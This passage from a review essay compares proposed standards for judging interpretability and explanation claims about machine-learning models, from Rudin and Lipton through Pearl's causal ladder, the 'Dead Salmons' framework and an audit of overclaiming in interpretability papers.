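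The amending regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards, which are meant to show companies how to meet their obligations, as one reason for the postponement. The legal texts require an explanation to match what the lender "actually" scored or applied, but they don't specify a test of faithfulness. Without a standard that does, lenders, auditors and courts have to choose a test themselves.

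### Using readable models instead

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that if an explanation matched an opaque model on every input, it could replace the model. If it matches on only 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person affected by the decision can't tell whether the explanation is right in their case.

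Rudin also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of a few meaningful columns. Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

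One reply is that accuracy matters more than readability when lives are at stake. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors often use treatments that work without knowing how they work. He argued that doctors should judge AI systems by careful tests of their accuracy and reliability. But the COVID-19 classifiers looked accurate until someone tried them at other hospitals, which shows how careful such tests need to be.

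Another reply is that readable weights can make people worse at correcting a model's mistakes, as happened in the apartment experiments. But the researchers found the mistake by reading those weights, so the result supports having experts inspect a model before use more than it supports making the model opaque.

Rudin's case is strongest in lending. If a lender uses a scorecard that adds up points, there are no joint effects, so a factor's Shapley value equals the effect of correcting that factor alone. This settles how to rank the reasons but leaves open the choice of reference. The case is weaker for X-rays because people can't interpret single pixels. Rudin and others developed ProtoPNet for such images, but in a test on photographs of birds, participants who saw a simplified version of its explanations still believed more than half of its wrong predictions.

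### A language model with named concepts

Large language models seem even less suited to this approach, but the company Guide Labs has tried to build interpretability into one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It extends the concept bottleneck, an older design in which a network first predicts concepts that people can name and then uses them to predict the output.

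Training such a model requires text labeled with concepts. The researchers derived more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens with them. In Steerling-8B, a concept module sits between the transformer layers and the final calculation of token scores. Each concept has a direction in the model's activations and adds a separate amount to each token's score.

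Suppose the score for the word "verdict" is 6, with 3.5 from a concept for courts, 1.5 from a concept for crime, and 1 from unnamed parts of the activations. These amounts add up to the full score, and setting the courts concept to zero lowers the score at that step by exactly 3.5. With a sparse autoencoder, in contrast, researchers have to find directions after training, and the reconstruction omits some of the activations.

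The design also addresses a weakness of deletion tests, which give a model inputs unlike those in its training data. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, so its training already included inputs with masks in place of words.

In tests across a thousandfold range of training compute, adding the concept module reduced performance by a small, constant amount. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on unnamed parts of their activations. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

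This is good evidence that named concepts needn't make a language model much weaker. But Steerling-8B isn't readable in Rudin's sense, because the transformer layers that set each concept's activity are as hard to read as any others. In the example, a user could see that the courts concept raised the score for "verdict", but would need other methods to find out why that concept was active.

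## Proposed scientific criteria for interpretability

Steerling-8B is interpretable in the sense that each named concept adds a known amount to the output, but not in the sense that a person could work through its calculations by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers used "interpretable" for several such properties, often without saying which one they meant.

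Lipton sorted the meanings of interpretability into two groups, transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how a model works. A model is simulatable if a person can step through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it always reaches the same solution. Post-hoc interpretability covers what people can learn from a model without necessarily seeing how it works, for instance from saliency maps, written explanations or similar examples.

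A model can have some of these properties and lack others. We understand the training of linear models well, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of inputs. A linear model's weights can also mislead, since the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune status. Lipton therefore rejected the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they are using, and anyone who offers a post-hoc method should state its purpose and show that the method achieves it.

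Lipton also warned against giving up accuracy for transparency without a good reason, a trade-off that Rudin later argued is often unnecessary.

### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim asked what sort of test could support a claim of interpretability. They argued that people need explanations when they can't write down everything they want from a system. Uncertainty about a missile's position doesn't call for an explanation, because statistics can quantify it. But a lender that wants to avoid discrimination can't list every form it might take, and an explanation might reveal one that no existing score measures.

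They proposed three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Test | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help | Cost and time |
| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's output | The simplified task may omit something important |
| Functionally-grounded | A formal measure stands in for people | A program counts the features a model uses | The measure may not reflect what helps people |

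Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures of interpretability most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the measure tracks something useful. They also accept such measures for immature methods and where experiments with people would be unethical. Researchers have often skipped this validation, although the HIVE experiments showed that automatic scores can poorly predict how people respond to an explanation.

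Jacovi and Goldberg proposed that researchers evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, without human ratings and as a matter of degree. By that standard, tests with people can't establish faithfulness. The proposals are compatible if researchers use each test only for the kind of claim it can support. For example, an explanation is useful if it helps people make better diagnoses, but finding out what the model depends on takes a different test, such as an ablation.

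### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show that it is wrong. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relied too much on intuition, and that this had sometimes produced illusory progress. They showed how to strengthen, in stages, a very weak hypothesis about selective neurons. For example, the claim that selective neurons matter is hard to refute because almost any effect would count in its favour. A more testable claim is that ablating the most selective units lowers accuracy more than ablating the same number of random units. The ablation experiments of Morcos and colleagues gave little support to claims of that kind.

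In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) add two more criteria and connect each one to a use. To repair a known fault, engineers need falsifiable claims about its cause. Auditors who suspect that correct outputs rest on bad reasoning need reproducible claims, which hold across repeated analyses and on new kinds of input. To find faults before release, developers need claims that predict where the model will fail.

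One example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it must choose a gender for "doctor" and chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron controls this choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men. Both descriptions are equally accurate on sentences like the training data, so repeating the analysis on such sentences can't show which is right. Testing the neuron on sentences about male nurses could.

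Lee and colleagues then judge four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the methods meets all three criteria. However, falsifiability is a property of claims more than of methods. Jain and Wallace tested the claim that attention weights explain predictions and found evidence against it, so at least that claim was falsifiable. The "no" for the reproducibility of sparse autoencoders is also too simple, because the share of features that reappear depends on the training method. Lee and colleagues are more convincing about the problems with steering. An intervention can affect several behaviours, work on one input but fail on a similar one, or have the same effect as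 an intervention on a different feature.

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on three rungs, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one below. Joshi and colleagues apply this ladder to interpretability, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Someone can read the refusal from these activations |
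| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | This change has this average effect on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful request. Would it have refused if the activations had been different? | The change would have caused a refusal in this case |

A probe that accurately predicts refusals from a model's activations can't show that those activations cause the refusals, because earlier layers might affect both by separate routes. An intervention that produces refusals doesn't show that its target is the only refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model might produce them too.

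Evidence from the right rung can still be consistent with several answers. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions together determine its value. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if the honest texts in a set are also the formal ones, a feature that matches "honesty" may match "formality" equally well.

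Joshi and colleagues accept some ambiguity in the answer. For example, the order in which an autoencoder lists its features doesn't matter. How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Steering may need only a group of dimensions that together contain a concept, while editing one fact requires separating it from other facts.

Counterfactual questions may be easier to answer about a neural network than about other systems. A doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently, but a researcher can rerun a classifier on the same photograph with one unit switched off. The researcher can then answer a counterfactual question about that photograph, but the answer depends on what else is held fixed, because later layers may compensate for the missing unit. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify what they hold fixed before they make a counterfactual claim.

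### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simple model that should answer questions about a complex one. Researchers choose the questions and how often each one comes up, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

risk(e) = E[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)]

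Here q is a randomly chosen question about the network, D is the error on that question, and E is the average over questions.

Suppose two people agree that unit 150 in VGG-16 signals airplanes, but one thinks the network uses the unit to recognise airfields and the other thinks the network ignores it. If they are asked only whether the unit will be active on a given photograph, they make the same predictions. When half the photographs show airplanes, the threshold rule from the original study is wrong 14.4% of the time, so both explanations have a risk of 0.144 and the evidence can't show which is right.

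If half the questions are instead about whether ablating the unit lowers accuracy on airfields, and it does, the first explanation's risk falls to 0.5 × 0.144 = 0.072. The second explanation is wrong on every new question, so its risk rises to 0.072 + 0.5 = 0.572.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | Sign of the problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
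| Estimation error | The result changes with the random seed or the sample of data | Repeated runs, confidence intervals, correction for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation considered has a high risk | Other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations have the same low risk | More informative interventions, or stricter limits on the explanations considered |
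| Mismatch with the claim | A probe finds information, and researchers report that the network computes with it | Null models, or a measurement of what the claim is about |

A null model is a version of the network or the data that lacks whatever the explanation is supposed to describe, such as the randomly initialised BERT in the paper's demonstration. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers, shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained network. Each rules out a different alternative. These tests can take little compute, because several need no retraining and as few as 20 random versions can give a p-value below 0.05.

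When several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. Some philosophers and researchers would choose the simplest, but in the small networks that Méloux and colleagues searched, the simplicity criterion did not narrow the choice to one circuit. Others hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, and the paper replies that they too need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

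Researchers could choose questions on which their favourite explanation does well, which is a weakness of the framework. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that they report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. It also exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, and studies of what users understand, from the framework.

### Lessons from neuroscience

Neuroscientists once hoped to explain how the brain recognises objects by finding cells that respond to faces or other particular things. They later had to ask what populations of cells represent and how other regions use that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, see interpretability research repeating this history and draw five principles from it:

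- **Treat the choice of component as a hypothesis.** In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from the population after they excluded the cells that were individually selective for it.
- **Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.** The category of an object is decodable from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these predict how people categorise it.
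- **Distinguish an effect from a role.** Briefly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but after permanent damage they recover. The immediate effect partly reflects the disruption of other regions.
- **Find out how the roles depend on one another.** When researchers briefly silenced one side of a region that mice use to plan movements, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time for the movement. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other.
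- **Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the component.** Separately trained autoencoders may find different features that cover nearly the same space, so the space may be a better object of study than any single feature.

They add that every one of these inferences depends on how researchers take the measurements.

Hu and colleagues say that earlier proposals, including that of Joshi and colleagues, lacked a general logic of inference. Their most useful addition is the distinction between an effect and a role. For example, ablating OpenAI's full-stop neuron might change the output whether the neuron signals a capital letter or helps to count sentences. To find its role, researchers would have to predict which later activations should change and which should not. But the principles are questions to ask, and they don't set a standard for a sufficient answer, such as how large an effect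 should be or in how many networks it should appear.

### A reporting checklist for feature attributions

Sarpong and Commey offer something more concrete, although only for feature attributions. Anyone who publishes such scores should report ten things:

1. The model, its training and the output that the scores explain
2. What counts as a feature, and any processing before display
3. The baseline input or reference data
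4. What it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method alters inputs
5. The path or sampling method
6. Which axioms the method satisfies
7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
8. The result of at least one randomization test
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. Known weaknesses that apply in this setting

They give a complete one-paragraph example for a credit model, including a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect.

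A reader with this information could often tell why two studies disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both studies explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then measuring the approximation error. The studies disagree about the model itself only if they still differ after these checks.

No professional body has adopted this proposed checklist as a standard. It also allows selective reporting. Different faithfulness scores favour different explanations, so an author who has to report only one score can choose the one that makes their method look best. The randomization test in item 8 is also weak, since random noise can pass it.

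### What "unit 150 detects airplanes" would require

Bau and colleagues based this label on the unit's overlap with airplanes, and showed that its activation alone could classify them fairly well. Each proposal would ask for something further:

| Proposal | Further evidence or information |
|---|---|
| Lipton | A statement that the claim concerns the meaning of one part, which leaves open whether anyone can follow the whole calculation |
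| Doshi-Velez and Kim | A test of whether the label helps someone, such as an engineer investigating wrong predictions of "airfield" |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | A measure of how well the label describes the unit's behaviour, for which kinds of photograph, without ratings of how convincing it looks |
| Leavitt and Morcos | A prediction that could fail, such as "ablating unit 150 hurts accuracy on airfields more than ablating any of 20 random units" |
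| Lee and colleagues | The same result on other collections of photographs, and a correct prediction of a new kind of error |
| Joshi and colleagues | Ablation or swapping, if the claim is that the network uses the unit, and a rerun of the photograph in question, if the claim is that the unit caused one prediction |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | A comparison with null models, a confidence interval, and a list of other labels that fit equally well |
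| Hu and colleagues | Tests of groups of units, of what later layers do with the signal, and of whether retrained networks develop something equivalent |
| Sarpong and Commey | Nothing, unless someone adds a saliency map for the unit, which would need all ten items |

The comparison with null models has to repeat the whole search for matches between units and concepts. With 512 units and 1,825 concepts, there were 934,400 possible matches, and some would look good by chance. The rotation test on AlexNet was an early null model of this kind, but it doesn't give a p-value for an individual unit in another network.

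A researcher could edit photographs to test whether unit 150 responds to airplanes or to their usual surroundings. If it responds to airplanes, erasing the airplane from a runway should lower its activation, and pasting one into a living room should raise it. To test whether the network uses this signal, the researcher would also have to change the unit's activation and measure accuracy on airfields and hangars. If accuracy doesn't change, the unit could still respond to airplanes, but the researcher would need to test for redundant units before rejecting the claim that the network relies on unit 150 to recognise airfields.

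### Usefulness as the test

Many of these criteria would be unnecessary if interpretability were only a means to a practical goal. In 2025, Neel Nanda and others proposed an approach they called pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should start from an ultimate goal, choose a measurable task on which success would bring that goal closer, and judge methods by their results on that task. On this view, researchers don't need a full account of the mechanism.

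There are good arguments for judging methods by their usefulness. Scores based on a model's internals can be high for networks that have learned nothing, whereas a fault that someone has found and fixed is harder to dispute. Methods have also been useful without providing a complete explanation. Concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve, and adding one direction to a language model's activations can make it refuse requests. Usefulness is not an easy standard to meet, either. After the *JAMA* trial with clinicians, a pragmatist would have no reason to recommend heatmaps as a safeguard against biased models, however faithful the heatmaps were.

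Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if the method has found something that also holds outside that task. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes on autoencoder features that failed on unfamiliar data. Lee and colleagues add that a refusal feature found with chat data did not carry over to web text.

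A pragmatist could answer that researchers discovered these failures by testing on new data, which doesn't require a theory of the mechanism. Such testing works when someone can collect data like those the model will be used on. It works less well when a spurious cue is present in all the test data, as a patient's sex could have been for the COVID-19 classifiers. Finding such a cue requires some evidence about what the network responds to, although this can be much less than a full account of how it works.

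*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position between the two. It accepts that explanations are tools for particular purposes, but points out that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty.

### Where the proposals conflict

The proposals all base the choice of test on the claim being made, and most require researchers to rule out specific alternatives to that claim. They differ on the role of people in evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider success on a real task with real users the most direct evidence, while Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness.

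The proposals also differ on what to do when several explanations fit. Lee and colleagues want a stable causal unit and regard it as a failure if different features seem to control the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would allow a report to list all the explanations that remain. A pragmatist might not mind which explanation is correct if they all lead to the same repair.

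The choice affects how we judge existing results. If an autoencoder's features change from one run to the next, Lee and colleagues count this against the method. Hu and colleagues would ask whether something more general, such as the space the features cover, has stayed the same. The stricter view is more relevant to someone who wants to remove one particular feature, but the space may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the information is there at all.

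### Whether published work follows them

The best evidence about current practice is an audit by Joshi and colleagues of 186 claims about the insides of models, from 50 papers published since 2021. For each claim, they compared the rung of the method with the rung the wording implied. The wording was stronger than the method allowed in 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score (95% interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of the claims, typically when researchers had intervened on some components and described the result as "the circuit". It was two rungs for 12.4%, for example when researchers had found some information with a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" it.

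Such wording was as common in the body of the papers as in their abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it. It was most common in papers about circuits, averaging 64% of claims per paper, and least common in applied work, at 35%. The audit also found some progress, in that interventions supported 150 of the 186 claims, while the other 36 rested on observation alone.

The percentages are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original labelling, with some checks by people. When seven models repeated the labelling, all seven agreed on whether there was a gap for only 48% of claims, and the same Claude model now found gaps in 41.9%. The labelling rules placed "encodes" and "represents" on the counterfactual rung, although many researchers use these words loosely, and ignored hedges such as "may". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional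 phrases, the share of claims with gaps fell from 53.5% to 47.0%.

Joshi and colleagues stress that the audit assessed the papers' wording, not whether their findings were true. One of the papers whose wording claimed more than its method supported described an algorithm that a small network had learned, and several other groups have since replicated its results.
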